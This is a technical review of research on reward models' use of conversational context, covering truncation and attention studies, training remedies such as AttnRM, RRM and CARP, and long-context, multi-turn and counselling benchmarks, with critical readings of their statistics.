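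The position of the relevant text also matters. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) used conversations of more than 300 tokens from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They split each conversation into ten equal parts and had GPT-4o decide whether each part mattered for judging the replies. Relevant parts appeared throughout the conversations, but most often at the end. Such data gives a model much more training in using the latest message than in using earlier facts like the lease.

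### Accuracy with most of the conversation removed

To measure how much the context contributed, Dou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a reward model on HH-RLHF. They then removed increasing amounts of context from validation examples, beginning at the start of each conversation. Accuracy was 72.0 percent with the full context and 71.9 percent with half of it removed. It was still 68.5 percent with 90 percent removed and 61.8 percent with 97 percent removed, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

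They conclude that the model has learned a shortcut and often relies mainly on the reply. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because they cut the text from the start, which removes the latest message last. In a 400-token conversation, the last 10 percent is 40 tokens, enough for a complete short request, while the last 3 percent is only 12. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points when the first 90 percent of the text was removed and by another 6.6 points when the next 7 percent was removed, so the model does use the latest message.

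The model seems to make very little use of anything before that. It could be neglecting the earlier messages, or those messages could seldom determine which reply is better in this dataset. Comparing the model with people who read the same shortened conversations could help distinguish the two explanations. With only a few words of context, the model still scored almost 12 points above guessing, so the replies themselves clearly contain a good deal of information about which is better.

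### What a small drop in accuracy can hide

The verdict may have changed for more than 3.5 percent of the pairs even though accuracy dropped by only 3.5 points, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Out of 1,000 pairs, the model would get 720 right with the full context and 685 right with 90 percent of it removed. All three rows of this table fit those results.

| Possible case | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Verdicts changed | Right afterwards |
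|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | 35 | 0 | 35 | 685 |
| An intermediate case | 135 | 100 | 235 | 685 |
| Most changes | 315 | 280 | 595 | 685 |

The number of corrected verdicts can't exceed 280, because only 280 were wrong to begin with. In general, if accuracy is p before the cut and q after it, the share of changed verdicts lies between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. Here, that range is 3.5 to 59.5 percent.

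Removing context is likely to correct some judgments as well as spoil others. When a model scores two replies almost equally, any change to the input can reverse their order, and this may help about as often as it hurts. The removed text may also have misled the model. These chance gains can hide serious damage in the overall accuracy. Suppose an early message decides the answer in 50 of the 1,000 conversations, and the model gets 45 of these right with the message but only 5 without it. If it happens to get 5 more pairs right elsewhere, accuracy falls by the same 3.5 points.

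A developer who clips conversations should therefore save both verdicts for every pair and count how many changed. The pairs whose verdicts changed are also the best to read by hand, because they show which kinds of message the model was using.

### Attention weights

Dou and colleagues also measured how the model distributes its attention across the context. The model processes text in layers, and in each layer a token's internal state draws on earlier tokens in proportions called attention weights. The researchers divided the context into five equal parts and averaged each part's share of attention over groups of four layers.

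Two special markers, one at the start of the text and one between the context and the reply, together received 60 to 89 percent of the attention, depending on the layers. The context received 5 to 22 percent and the reply 6 to 20 percent.

The researchers describe this as insufficient attention to the context, but these figures don't show that the model concentrated on the reply at the context's expense. The context as a whole received more attention than the reply in five of the seven groups of layers, the same amount in one and slightly less in another. Attention is also an uncertain measure of how much each part of the text influences the model. The marker between context and reply, which received 27 to 40 percent of the attention, comes after every message in the conversation, so its internal state can already contain information from those messages.

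On RMB, a separate benchmark, they report that the model paid more attention to the context when its verdict was right than when it was wrong. But the published values add up to about one within the context, so they show how attention was spread across the context, not how much it received. In five of the seven groups of layers, the opening fifth of the conversation received a larger share of that attention when the verdict was right. This fits the idea that early messages matter, but the correct and incorrect cases are different conversations, which may differ in other ways.

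### Edited conversations

A more direct test is to edit the conversation and keep the reply the same. Dou and colleagues describe a user who asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet and receives advice about meal preparation and balanced meals. The reward model scored this reply 3.06. They rewrote the conversation so that the last question was about reducing the user's environmental impact. The reply no longer answered the question, but its score fell only to 2.91.

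Their other example is closer to the tenant's case. A user says early on that they need a laptop mainly for work and browsing, and in their last message asks for models suitable for everyday office work. The reply recommends three powerful gaming laptops, and the reward model scored it 1.52. When the researchers changed the last message to "Can you recommend a few more laptops?", the score rose to 2.36. The user's needs had little effect on the score once the last message no longer repeated them, even though they were still in the conversation.

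The researchers picked both cases by hand, and both compare scores across different conversations. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within a conversation, so 3.06 in one conversation and 2.91 in another may not be on the same scale. A sounder test gives the model the same two replies in each context and checks whether the one that scores higher changes.

The researchers ran such a test with RPR, the dataset from Pitis and colleagues in which a change of context reverses the better reply. When the scenario changed, the reward model trained on HH-RLHF kept its old preference in 81 percent of cases and made the correct change in 19 percent. Keeping the old preference is right half the time, so these figures imply an accuracy of about 59.5 percent:

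0.81 × 0.5 + 0.19 × 1 = 0.595

When Pitis and colleagues tested Mistral RM with scenarios, it scored 74.9 percent, so it must have changed its preference correctly in at least half of the pairs. Neither model had any training on RPR, so how much a reward model neglects context depends heavily on the model and its ordinary training data. A figure from one reward model trained on HH-RLHF shouldn't be generalized to all reward models, although several of the models that Pitis and colleagues tested also ignored instructions to prefer nonsense or poor replies.

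### Missing and wrong questions in mathematics

Mathematics allows a cleaner experiment because an answer is either correct or not. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025; not the group that built ContextualJudgeBench) tested reward models that estimate the probability that a worked solution is correct. They used these models to pick the best of N sampled solutions, then repeated the selection with the question removed and with it replaced by one from a different problem.

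The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the reward model chose one of eight solutions, averaged over four sets of problems. A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 wrote the solutions in the top two rows, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 specialised for mathematics wrote the others. One Llama reward model learned from labels on whole solutions and the other from labels on each step.

| Reward model | No selection | With question | Without question | Wrong question |
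|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole-solution labels | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step labels | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |

Xu and colleagues take these results as evidence that the question matters little and that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent. The small drops in the Skywork rows are weak support for this, because selection improved those results by only about 2 points, so there was little gain to lose when the question was removed. Chance differences can also be as large as the effect. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the smaller Skywork model chose better without the question than with it, by 86.4 to 84.6 percent, a difference of nine problems.

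The Llama rows are more informative because selection helped more. When given the question, the model with whole-solution labels improved on no selection by 10.4 points. Without the question, it lost 3.0 of those points, or 29 percent. The model with step labels lost 1.9 of 8.2 points, or 23 percent. These losses are moderate, but large enough to show that the question matters.

The results with the wrong question also contradict that reading. Replacing the question removed the whole benefit of selection for both Llama models and for the larger Skywork model. It would have changed nothing if these models ignored the question, so they must have compared each solution with the question they received.

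The loss without the question is probably smaller because solutions repeat much of it. Suppose Tom has 12 apples and gives away 5, and the problem asks how many are left. A typical solution begins "Tom starts with 12 apples and gives away 5", so a reward model can check the subtraction without the problem statement. But it can't detect a misreading. If the problem had asked how many apples Tom gave away, a solution ending in 7 would be wrong but would look just as sound on its own. Xu and colleagues don't count misreadings separately from calculation errors, so their averages don't show whether most of the lost points came from misreadings.

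The researchers also measured how much each alteration changed the score. Removing the question changed it less than removing half of the solution did, and changed the ranking of the solutions the least of all the alterations. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the score more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They interpret this as a sign that the models check consistency instead of understanding the problem. But a correct solution becomes wrong when the numbers in the question change, so its score should change too.

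Cutting part of a conversation can have the same effect as removing the user's question or replacing it with a wrong one. If the reply repeats the detail that was cut, the reward model may still be able to judge the reply. When the tenant's message about the lease is cut, the reward model judges the reply about leaning the mirror as an answer to a question the tenant didn't really ask.

### Separating the reply from the context

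Swapping the prompt can matter much less in ordinary preference data than it did in mathematics, where it changed which solution won. Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, on two of the datasets used to train it. They replaced the prompt for each pair of replies with randomly chosen prompts and recalculated the reward gap. The gaps still clustered around their original values.

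A model that judged only how well each reply met the request would have little reason to keep its preference when the prompt is replaced with a random question, since neither reply answers it. But some persistence is reasonable, because a reply with a false statement or garbled grammar is usually worse than one without, whatever the prompt. The experiment also uses unrelated prompts, and a model might respond better to a small, relevant change, such as an added lease clause.

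Mao and colleagues therefore split the reward gap into two parts. For a context x and replies y₁ and y₂,

Δr(x, y₁, y₂) = Δr₁(x, y₁, y₂) + Δr₂(y₁, y₂)

Here Δr₂ is the gap in prompt-free reward, which stays the same whatever the context, and Δr₁ is the prompt-related gap. Suppose a reward model scores drilling 3 points above the leaning mirror when there is no lease and 1 point above it when the lease forbids drilling, and that the two situations are equally common. The prompt-free gap is then +2 in favour of drilling, and the prompt-related gap is +1 without the lease and −1 with it. The lease shifts the scores in the right direction, but not enough to outweigh the prompt-free gap in favour of drilling.

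The obvious way to calculate the prompt-free gap is to average the reward gap over contexts. This works in the mirror example, but it fails when one context has an extreme gap. If y₁ leads by 20 points under one prompt and y₂ leads by 1 point under nine others, the average is +1.1 in favour of y₁, although the model prefers y₂ in nine cases out of ten. The researchers instead choose the value of Δr₂ that satisfies

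E[σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂)] = ½

where E is the average over contexts. This gives −0.78 in the example, which correctly favours y₂. The left side falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so a computer can find the value by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. The researchers derive this rule by requiring that the prompt-related preferences contain no information about the prompt-free ones, while keeping as much information of their own as possible.

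The average should cover only contexts in which the two replies could plausibly occur. Few datasets contain many contexts for the same pair, so the researchers draw prompts from the whole dataset and weight each one based on how likely it is to produce the two replies. For example, a question about taxes gets almost no weight for a pair of replies about mirrors. The method does not require a second reward model.

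During training, Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap, which is the chosen reply's lead over the rejected one in prompt-free reward, to decide which pairs to prioritise. If that lead is already large, the loss on the pair is low before the model has learned anything about the prompt. They report that this training method outperformed strong baselines on standard tests. Their stated ideal is a model whose preferences depend only on prompt-related information. This seems too strict, because a reward model should still prefer true statements to false ones, even when their truth doesn't depend on the prompt.

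### Training on attention

The remedy from Dou and colleagues, called AttnRM, acts on the attention weights. A language model first marks which tenths of a conversation are relevant to judging the replies. The training loss for each pair then becomes

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − (β/2)(Z⁺ + Z⁻) + (γ/2)(J⁺ + J⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected replies. Z is the average attention to the relevant tokens when the model scores each reply, and J measures how unevenly that attention is spread. Without the J term, the model could satisfy the loss by fixing on a few tokens. The researchers set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.2.

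AttnRM handled the edited conversations better. Its score for the diet advice fell from 2.89 to 1.57 when the question changed, and its score for the gaming laptops stayed low, at 1.37 and 1.41. Higher attention to the context after training proves little, since the loss directly rewards it. Accuracy on data from other sources is a better test, and the average across four such sets rose from 58.8 to 60.7 percent. WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models and doesn't target context, reached 60.1 percent on the same sets.

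The researchers also trained policies with the reward models and had GPT-4o compare their outputs. On helpfulness, the AttnRM policy won 38 percent of comparisons against the policy from the ordinary reward model and lost 22 percent. On summaries of Reddit posts, it won 62 percent and lost 29 percent. The larger lead on summaries makes sense, because a summary can't be judged without the post. But each result comes from about 100 prompts, and all the experiments use one base model.

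### Replies from other conversations

Liu and colleagues change the data instead of the loss. For each prompt they take its own two replies and four more from two randomly chosen examples. This gives 15 possible pairs, one of which is the original. They label the other 14 by two rules:

- If only one reply was written for the prompt, that reply wins.
- If neither reply was written for the prompt, the result is a tie.

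The tie rule targets the behaviour that Mao and colleagues found. If the gap between two replies' scores reflects the quality of the writing, it remains under a random prompt, but under the rule it should be zero. Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach the model much, so the researchers took a random half and kept only the pairs for which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The dataset grew from 700,000 to 2.4 million examples.

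A reward model trained this way, called RRM, raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. The largest gain was on difficult chat comparisons, from 51.5 to 65.6 percent, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent.

The researchers also checked whether RRM relied less on features of the reply alone. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen replies in the training data, trained both kinds of model, and then added the same phrase to some of the candidates in best-of-N sampling. RRM picked those candidates less often. In ordinary best-of-64 sampling, it also chose much shorter replies, averaging 1,770 characters against 2,992 for the standard model. Its choices still had the higher win rate against GPT-4, even before adjusting for length.

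RRM probably wouldn't solve the tenant's problem. Its added pairs contrast a reply about mirrors with a reply about something unrelated, such as sourdough bread, and the latest message is enough to tell which one fits. The tenant's two replies are both about mirrors, and only an earlier detail separates them. The added pairs train the model to check whether a reply matches the subject of the request, which is necessary for using context but far from sufficient.

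The rules can also produce wrong labels. Suppose a prompt asks for help with a crime, the rejected reply to that prompt gives the help, and a polite refusal is taken from another example. The refusal is the better reply, but the rule labels it as worse. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected reply is still acceptable for its own prompt, which is false here.

### Predicting the prompt from the reply

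*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, by Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), presents another approach, CARP. A small model learns to use the reply to predict a numerical representation of the prompt. If a reply addresses the prompt closely, the prediction error should be low. CARP adds this error to the reward model's training loss so that replies with a high error get lower rewards.

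To train the predictor, Lu and colleagues collected four replies to each of 20,000 prompts. The replies share the prompt's subject but differ in style, so the predictor learns to ignore style. The predictor's error was lower for the chosen reply than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7 percent of cases. The error distinguished chosen replies from rejected ones no better than guessing, so it measures something the human labels don't capture.

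The most revealing test uses two long versions of the same reply, one that stays on topic and one that drifts slightly from the question. An ordinary reward model built on Gemma 2 9B scored the on-topic version higher in 50.0 percent of cases, no better than chance. With CARP, the figure was 64.2 percent. Many standard comparisons don't require a reward model to notice such drift, which helps explain how the ordinary model still reached 83.2 percent on RewardBench.

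They also trained their own version of RRM on the same 70,000 pairs. It scored 85.9 percent on RewardBench, against 86.8 percent for CARP. RRM improved on an ordinary reward model overall in both experiments, but the gains were in different categories. In the original work, RRM improved on safety and got worse on reasoning. In the later one, safety accuracy fell from 89.7 to 81.0 percent, while reasoning rose from 82.9 to 91.4 percent. The later version used less data and a different type of reward model, so the cause of the difference isn't clear.

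CARP also lost a little accuracy on safety. A good refusal often contains little about the request, which makes it look off topic. The researchers had to switch off the extra term for the most extreme pairs. CARP's training data is mostly single exchanges, and the experiments don't show whether predicting the prompt would help a model use a fact from ten messages earlier.

### Requests written for each reply

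Zhou and Li's benchmark, *RMGAP*, pairs each reply with a request written to suit it, so a model that judges by the reply alone can do no better than chance. One task asks what "armed robbery" means. A terse, highly formal reply is best for someone who wants a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a community safety workshop for teenagers. The researchers checked the mathematics and code for correctness, so a model shouldn't be able to choose between replies in those tasks by spotting a wrong answer.

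Newer training has raised pairwise accuracy a little. Skywork's earlier reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7 percent, and its successor on the same base scored 68.0 percent. A much larger model did only about as well as the best reward model, which has 8 billion parameters and scored 70.0 percent. Qwen3-235B, a general model with 235 billion parameters, scored 69.8 percent when it ranked all four replies at once.

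The two models differed much more when Zhou and Li reworded the requests. The large general model ranked the replies in the same order across all three wordings in only 16 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for the small reward model. High consistency isn't necessarily good, because a model that ignored the request completely would be perfectly consistent. This measure is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

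Accuracy was lower on reasoning tasks than on chat. The best reward model scored 65.9 percent on reasoning and 73.1 percent on chat. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical and programming answers leave less room for differences in style, which makes the right choice harder to identify.

### What ordinary preference data teaches

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that ordinary preference data can make a model worse at using context. Its benchmark contains 3,725 comparisons of text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. A person wrote a criterion for each comparison, and three people judged which reply was better by that criterion or whether the replies tied. Which of the same two replies wins can therefore depend on the criterion.

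They trained a reward model on 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a stated criterion, then repeated the training with only the ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent, with ties included.

| Training data | Text comparisons | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original general model) | 61.4 | 46.7 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 54.9 | 58.7 |
| Ordinary pairs and pairs with criteria | 75.3 | 65.4 |

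On text, the model was less accurate after training on ordinary pairs alone than before any reward training. Adding pairs with stated criteria raised its accuracy by 20 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that ordinary pairs teach the model one fixed idea of quality. The extra pairs made up only about a fifth of the better model's training data, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

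The criterion in these comparisons is a short, prominent instruction in the system prompt. The large gain therefore shows that a reward model can learn to apply a stated standard. Inferring an unstated standard from a remark about a lease is harder, and none of this training data was designed to teach that.

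## How well do reward models judge long conversations and documents?

With a longer input limit, the reward model's input includes the tenant's message about the lease that was clipped from the conversation. It also includes thousands of tokens about paint and lamps, so the model has to find the one message that matters among them.

### A benchmark with long inputs

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench to test reward models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. It has 1,000 pairs of replies and 900 sets of two, three or four replies to rank. The tasks include answering questions about documents, summarizing, citing sources, and handling code, mathematics and unsafe requests.

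The researchers started from existing datasets that supply a question, a long text and a reference answer. They had several language models write replies, then scored the replies with an automatic measure chosen for each task. For summaries they used ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that a reply and the reference share in the same order. They labeled the reply with the higher score as the better one, and the margin was usually 40 to 80 percent.

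ROUGE-L scores a summary by the wording it shares with the reference, so an accurate summary in different words can score lower than one that copies the reference's phrases but gets a date wrong. Some labels are therefore probably wrong, and even a perfect judge would score below 100 percent.

The researchers often produced weaker replies by damaging the text they gave the writing model. They removed the documents containing the answer, cut 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, or added 4,000 to 8,000 irrelevant ones. The judge received the full text. This is the reverse of the tenant's case, where the policy had the whole conversation and the reward model had only part of it.

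In a first experiment, Tang and colleagues gave four generative models 150 pairs in each of seven length bands, for each of two kinds of task. With fewer than 1,000 tokens of context, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four models fell below 50 percent accuracy, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. On reasoning tasks with 128,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored zero.

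The drop at 4,000 tokens isn't a general limit. In a broader test by the same researchers, Llama 3.3 scored 74.9 percent at 4,000 tokens and 36.5 percent at 128,000, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 57.9 to 80.9 percent. Long texts probably weren't easier for Gemini to judge, because the mix of tasks also changes with length. Safety questions, on which it scored 37.9 percent, make up about a quarter of the examples at 4,000 tokens and none of those at 128,000.

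### Scores below chance

Long-RewardBench gives a model one point when it selects the better reply and none otherwise, so garbled output scores the same as a wrong choice. A model that can't follow a long text should score about 50 percent on pairs, the same as guessing. To score zero, it would have to pick the wrong reply every time or fail to produce a usable choice.

If a share f of the outputs is unusable and the model is right in a share a of the others, its score is (1 − f) × a. Llama's 36.5 percent could mean that 27 percent of its outputs were unusable and it guessed on the rest, or that half were unusable and it was right on 73 percent of the others. Tang and colleagues read outputs and found that models given long inputs often did not follow the required format or wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts. They blame format failures for most of the scores below chance,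 but the published accuracies count unusable outputs and wrong verdicts together.

The difference matters to a developer. Software can detect a missing verdict and ask again, whereas a wrong verdict goes into training unnoticed.

Some of the zero scores probably reflect only a limit on input length. Gemma 2 27B, which was designed for inputs of about 8,000 tokens, scored 44.0 percent at 4,000 tokens, 13.6 percent at 8,000, and zero at 16,000 and above.

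### Learning from short extracts

Training data for a long-context judge needs reliable verdicts on long texts, and even strong models often fail to give them. Tang and colleagues' solution was to make the text short while the verdict was written and long again for training. The first stage has four steps:

1. Find the passages that matter for judging the replies.
2. Ask a strong model to judge the replies with only those passages.
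3. Put the discarded passages back, so that the text returns to its full length.
4. Train the smaller model to give the strong model's verdict from the full text.

The second stage trains the model to write explanations that agree with its verdicts. Several strong models score each reply separately, and a majority vote settles which scores to trust. An explanation that fits the agreed result becomes the preferred output J⁺, and explanations that don't fit become the rejected outputs J⁻. With ℓ(J) for the average log-probability per token that the model gives to an output, the loss is

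−log σ(β ℓ(J⁺) − β mean ℓ(J⁻) − γ)

where β sets the scale and γ is a margin by which the consistent explanation should win. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took at most 36 hours on eight graphics processors.

The table gives the results in percent. The researchers reported the overall scores. The column for pairs shows the average of their scores for the seven kinds of task, weighted by the number of pairs in each.

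| Model | Pairs only | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 61 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63 | 42.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 72 | 50.1 |
| The same scalar model, after training | 72 | 52.4 |

Qwen3-8B overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it started below chance, so part of its gain must come from learning to produce usable verdicts. The gains by length fit this explanation. Its accuracy on pairs rose from 25.2 to 87.0 percent at 128,000 tokens, but only from 48.2 to 51.8 percent at 8,000 tokens, where it had started close to chance. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which has short inputs, fell from 81.5 to 78.1 percent.

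The scalar model always outputs a number, so it can't fail on format. Without any of this training, it chose correctly in about 72 percent of pairs, more often than any generative model in the table. Much of the apparent sharp drop in reward models' accuracy on long inputs may therefore come from having them write their verdicts.

The rankings make the overall scores hard to interpret, so the pairwise comparisons are safer evidence. The chance level of 37.5 percent assumes that a ranking counts only if every reply is in the right place. The researchers' scoring formula instead gives partial credit for each correctly placed reply, so guessing would average 43.4 percent, almost exactly the trained Qwen3-8B's score. When only two replies are ranked, chance is 50 percent by either method, yet the scalar Skywork model scored 41.0 percent. Format failures can't explain that. Either the model tends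 to prefer replies that the automatic measures score lower, or something is wrong with the labels or the scoring in that part of the benchmark.

Tang and colleagues also used a judge trained on long inputs to pick the better of two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the answers it picked. The model's average on LongBench, a test of long-text tasks, rose from 34.97 to 35.90. When the judge's original version picked the answers, the average fell to 34.56. These differences are small.

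### Current models on the same benchmark

Newer models do much better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested them in autumn 2026 on 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench, with contexts of about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Some of the judges were decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. The columns by length cover the 216 pairs that fit the input limit of Kev-4B, the smallest judge in the table. The last column covers all 243. All figures are percentages.

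| Judge | 4K (59 pairs) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) | All 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 81.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 | 71.8 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 70.8 |
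| Kev-4B (decision model) | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 76.3 | 66.1 | 39.6 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 45.9 |

GPT-5.6's performance declines little as inputs get longer. Kev-4B matches the large models at 4,000 tokens but drops about 20 points at 8,000, so a developer who tests a small judge only on short inputs could badly overestimate how well it judges long ones. The 64,000-token column has too few pairs to support any conclusion.

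The figures for d1-ultra have the same problem as the scores below chance. Its input limit is 32,000 tokens, and Subramanian counted each of the 92 pairs it couldn't process as an error. It was right on 73.8 percent of the pairs it did answer.

Opus 5.5 did no better than the much cheaper Haiku 5.5 here, although it scored 94.7 percent to Haiku's 70.1 percent on JudgeBench, a set of difficult short comparisons with checkable answers. Opus may be worse at using long texts. It may also disagree with labels derived from measures such as ROUGE-L, sometimes with good reason. Human verdicts on the pairs it got wrong would show which explanation is right.

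### Pairs that differ only in the last reply

Long documents test whether a judge can find a fact. Long conversations also contain the chatbot's own earlier replies, which can be inconsistent with one another. Most preference data contains little information about such inconsistencies, because the two conversations in a pair are usually identical up to the last reply.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a paint in its second reply and warns against it in its fourth. If the two conversations in a preference pair differ only in the sixth reply, both contain the contradiction, so its effect cancels out in the difference between their rewards. The reward model can learn from the pair which sixth reply is better, but not that the contradiction was a fault.

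*MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro continues the opening of a conversation from an existing dataset twice, writing both the user's and the assistant's messages for up to five turns. In one version the assistant answers normally, while in the other it invents a closely related but different request at every turn and answers that instead. For example, a user who asks how to paint a bathroom ceiling might get good advice about painting a bedroom ceiling. The invented requests are left out of the transcript, so the second conversation reads as a series of competent replies to questions the user didn't ask.

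The simulated user reacts to each version separately, so the user's later messages can also differ. The Bradley-Terry loss then compares scores from different contexts, whereas the two replies in an ordinary pair share the same context.

Li and colleagues added 31,000 such pairs to about 73,000 from Skywork's preference data and trained a scalar reward model on Gemma 2 9B. They tested it by having it choose among two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those guided by a model trained on the Skywork pairs alone, generally by a wider margin when there were more candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.7 to 87.2 percent, mostly through better results on reasoning.

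These results are encouraging but narrow. The same Gemini model produced the training conversations and judged the outcome, so the reward model may have learned Gemini's preferences as much as what makes a conversation good. The researchers also discarded every conversation of more than 2,048 tokens. As with the pairs added for RRM, the latest message is usually enough to identify the worse reply, so these pairs may not teach a model to use earlier turns.

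### Scoring turns or whole conversations

A reward model can score each reply given everything before it, r(hₜ, yₜ), where hₜ is the history up to turn t and yₜ is the reply, or it can give the finished conversation a single score, R(C). Turn-level scores are more useful for training because they identify the reply that caused a problem. A conversation-level score can penalise faults that emerge only over many turns, such as repetition, but doesn't show which reply to change. Both need the history, so if the tenant's first message is missing from hₜ, scoring turn by turn leads to the same error as before.

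*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents 32,459 human preference annotations for conversations that mix text and images. People judged individual turns on four qualities, including how well a reply fitted the conversation so far, and whole conversations on five, including completeness and consistency of style. Judge models trained on turn-level preferences matched people's choices better than those trained on conversation-level preferences.

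Training judges on preferences about either whole conversations or single turns also helped them predict the other kind, and the transfer was easier from conversations to turns. Chen and colleagues attribute this to people's overall preferences being more stable than their reactions to a single reply. Judges trained only on the first few turns predicted preferences in later turns better when they were trained on more turns, but the benefit shrank for turns further ahead.

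General models of early 2025 were poor judges of these conversations. They agreed with people about 60 percent of the time on turns and markedly less on whole conversations. GPT-4o's numerical ratings correlated with people's at 0.24 for turns and 0.15 for conversations. When choosing between two candidates, however, five models did no better on turns, where they averaged 50 to 54 percent, than on conversations, where they averaged 51 to 55 percent. Both results are close to guessing. Images also make judging harder, so the models might do better on text-only conversations.

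### Counselling over six sessions

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on text conversations that run over several sessions. It used 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of counselling, with six sessions each. Some cases came from textbooks and a professional association, and others were simulated. The reward model has to pick out the counsellor's original reply from replies that language models wrote to contain a subtle fault, such as judging the client or weakening the client's motivation.

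The benchmark has 6,948 pairs and 6,945 larger sets, each containing the original reply and four faulty ones. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs, and their majority choice matched the label in 96 percent of them. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 50 on pairs and 20 on the larger sets.

| Reward model | Pairs | One good reply among five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (scalar) | 86.5 | 67.0 |
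| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (general model) | 78.0 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o mini (general model) | 83.7 | 62.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 83.7 | 60.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 73.1 | 45.6 |

The last model in the table did very well on *RewardBench 2*, so a high rank on a general leaderboard doesn't guarantee good judgement in a specialised conversation.

Zhou and colleagues take the lower scores on the larger sets as a sign that pairs overstate how well reward models work, but some drop is unavoidable because the good reply has to win four comparisons instead of one. The best scalar model judged 86.5 percent of pairs correctly. If its errors were independent, it would judge 0.865⁴, or about 56 percent, of the larger sets correctly, but it reached 67 percent.

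Each of these judges read a summary of earlier sessions, a summary of the current session so far, and the latest exchanges, rather than six full sessions of conversation. This kept the inputs short, so PRMB measures judgement from a summarized context. The best scalar model's average across the two kinds of test rose from 75.8 percent in early sessions to 81.2 percent in late ones, while most models became worse at finding the good reply among five in the middle and later sessions. The researchers didn't repeat the test without the summaries or with full transcripts. A judge could score well by noticing faults in the replies alone, so the results don't show how much any of them relied on the client's history.

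### Judging running notes

Some systems handle a long text by reading it in pieces and updating their notes after each piece. The notes then serve as a summarized context, so a judge that could detect when they have lost a fact would be valuable. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as Long-RewardBench, tests this skill. The judge receives the original text, two sequences of notes and the result that each led to, and has to choose the better sequence. The benchmark has 2,400 pairs, with 8,000 to 128,000 tokens of context.

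The researchers made the worse sequence by withholding part of the source, adding irrelevant material to the notes, or skipping the updates after some turns of a conversation. Another third of the pairs concern long pieces of writing. In these pairs, the drafts so far serve as notes, and the worse sequence breaks some of the instructions.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 13 models, at 74.75 percent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 71.63. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.17, but the researchers counted outputs that their software couldn't read as wrong, so its score again mixes formatting failures with bad judgement. Newer models often beat older ones regardless of size. Qwen3-4B, for instance, is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B but scored 52.42.

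On documents, Opus 4.5 chose correctly in about 92 percent of the pairs with withheld information and about 50 percent of those with irrelevant additions. Irrelevant additions often do no visible harm, because both sequences can still lead to the right answer. When this happens, judges also tended to favour whichever sequence came first in the input.

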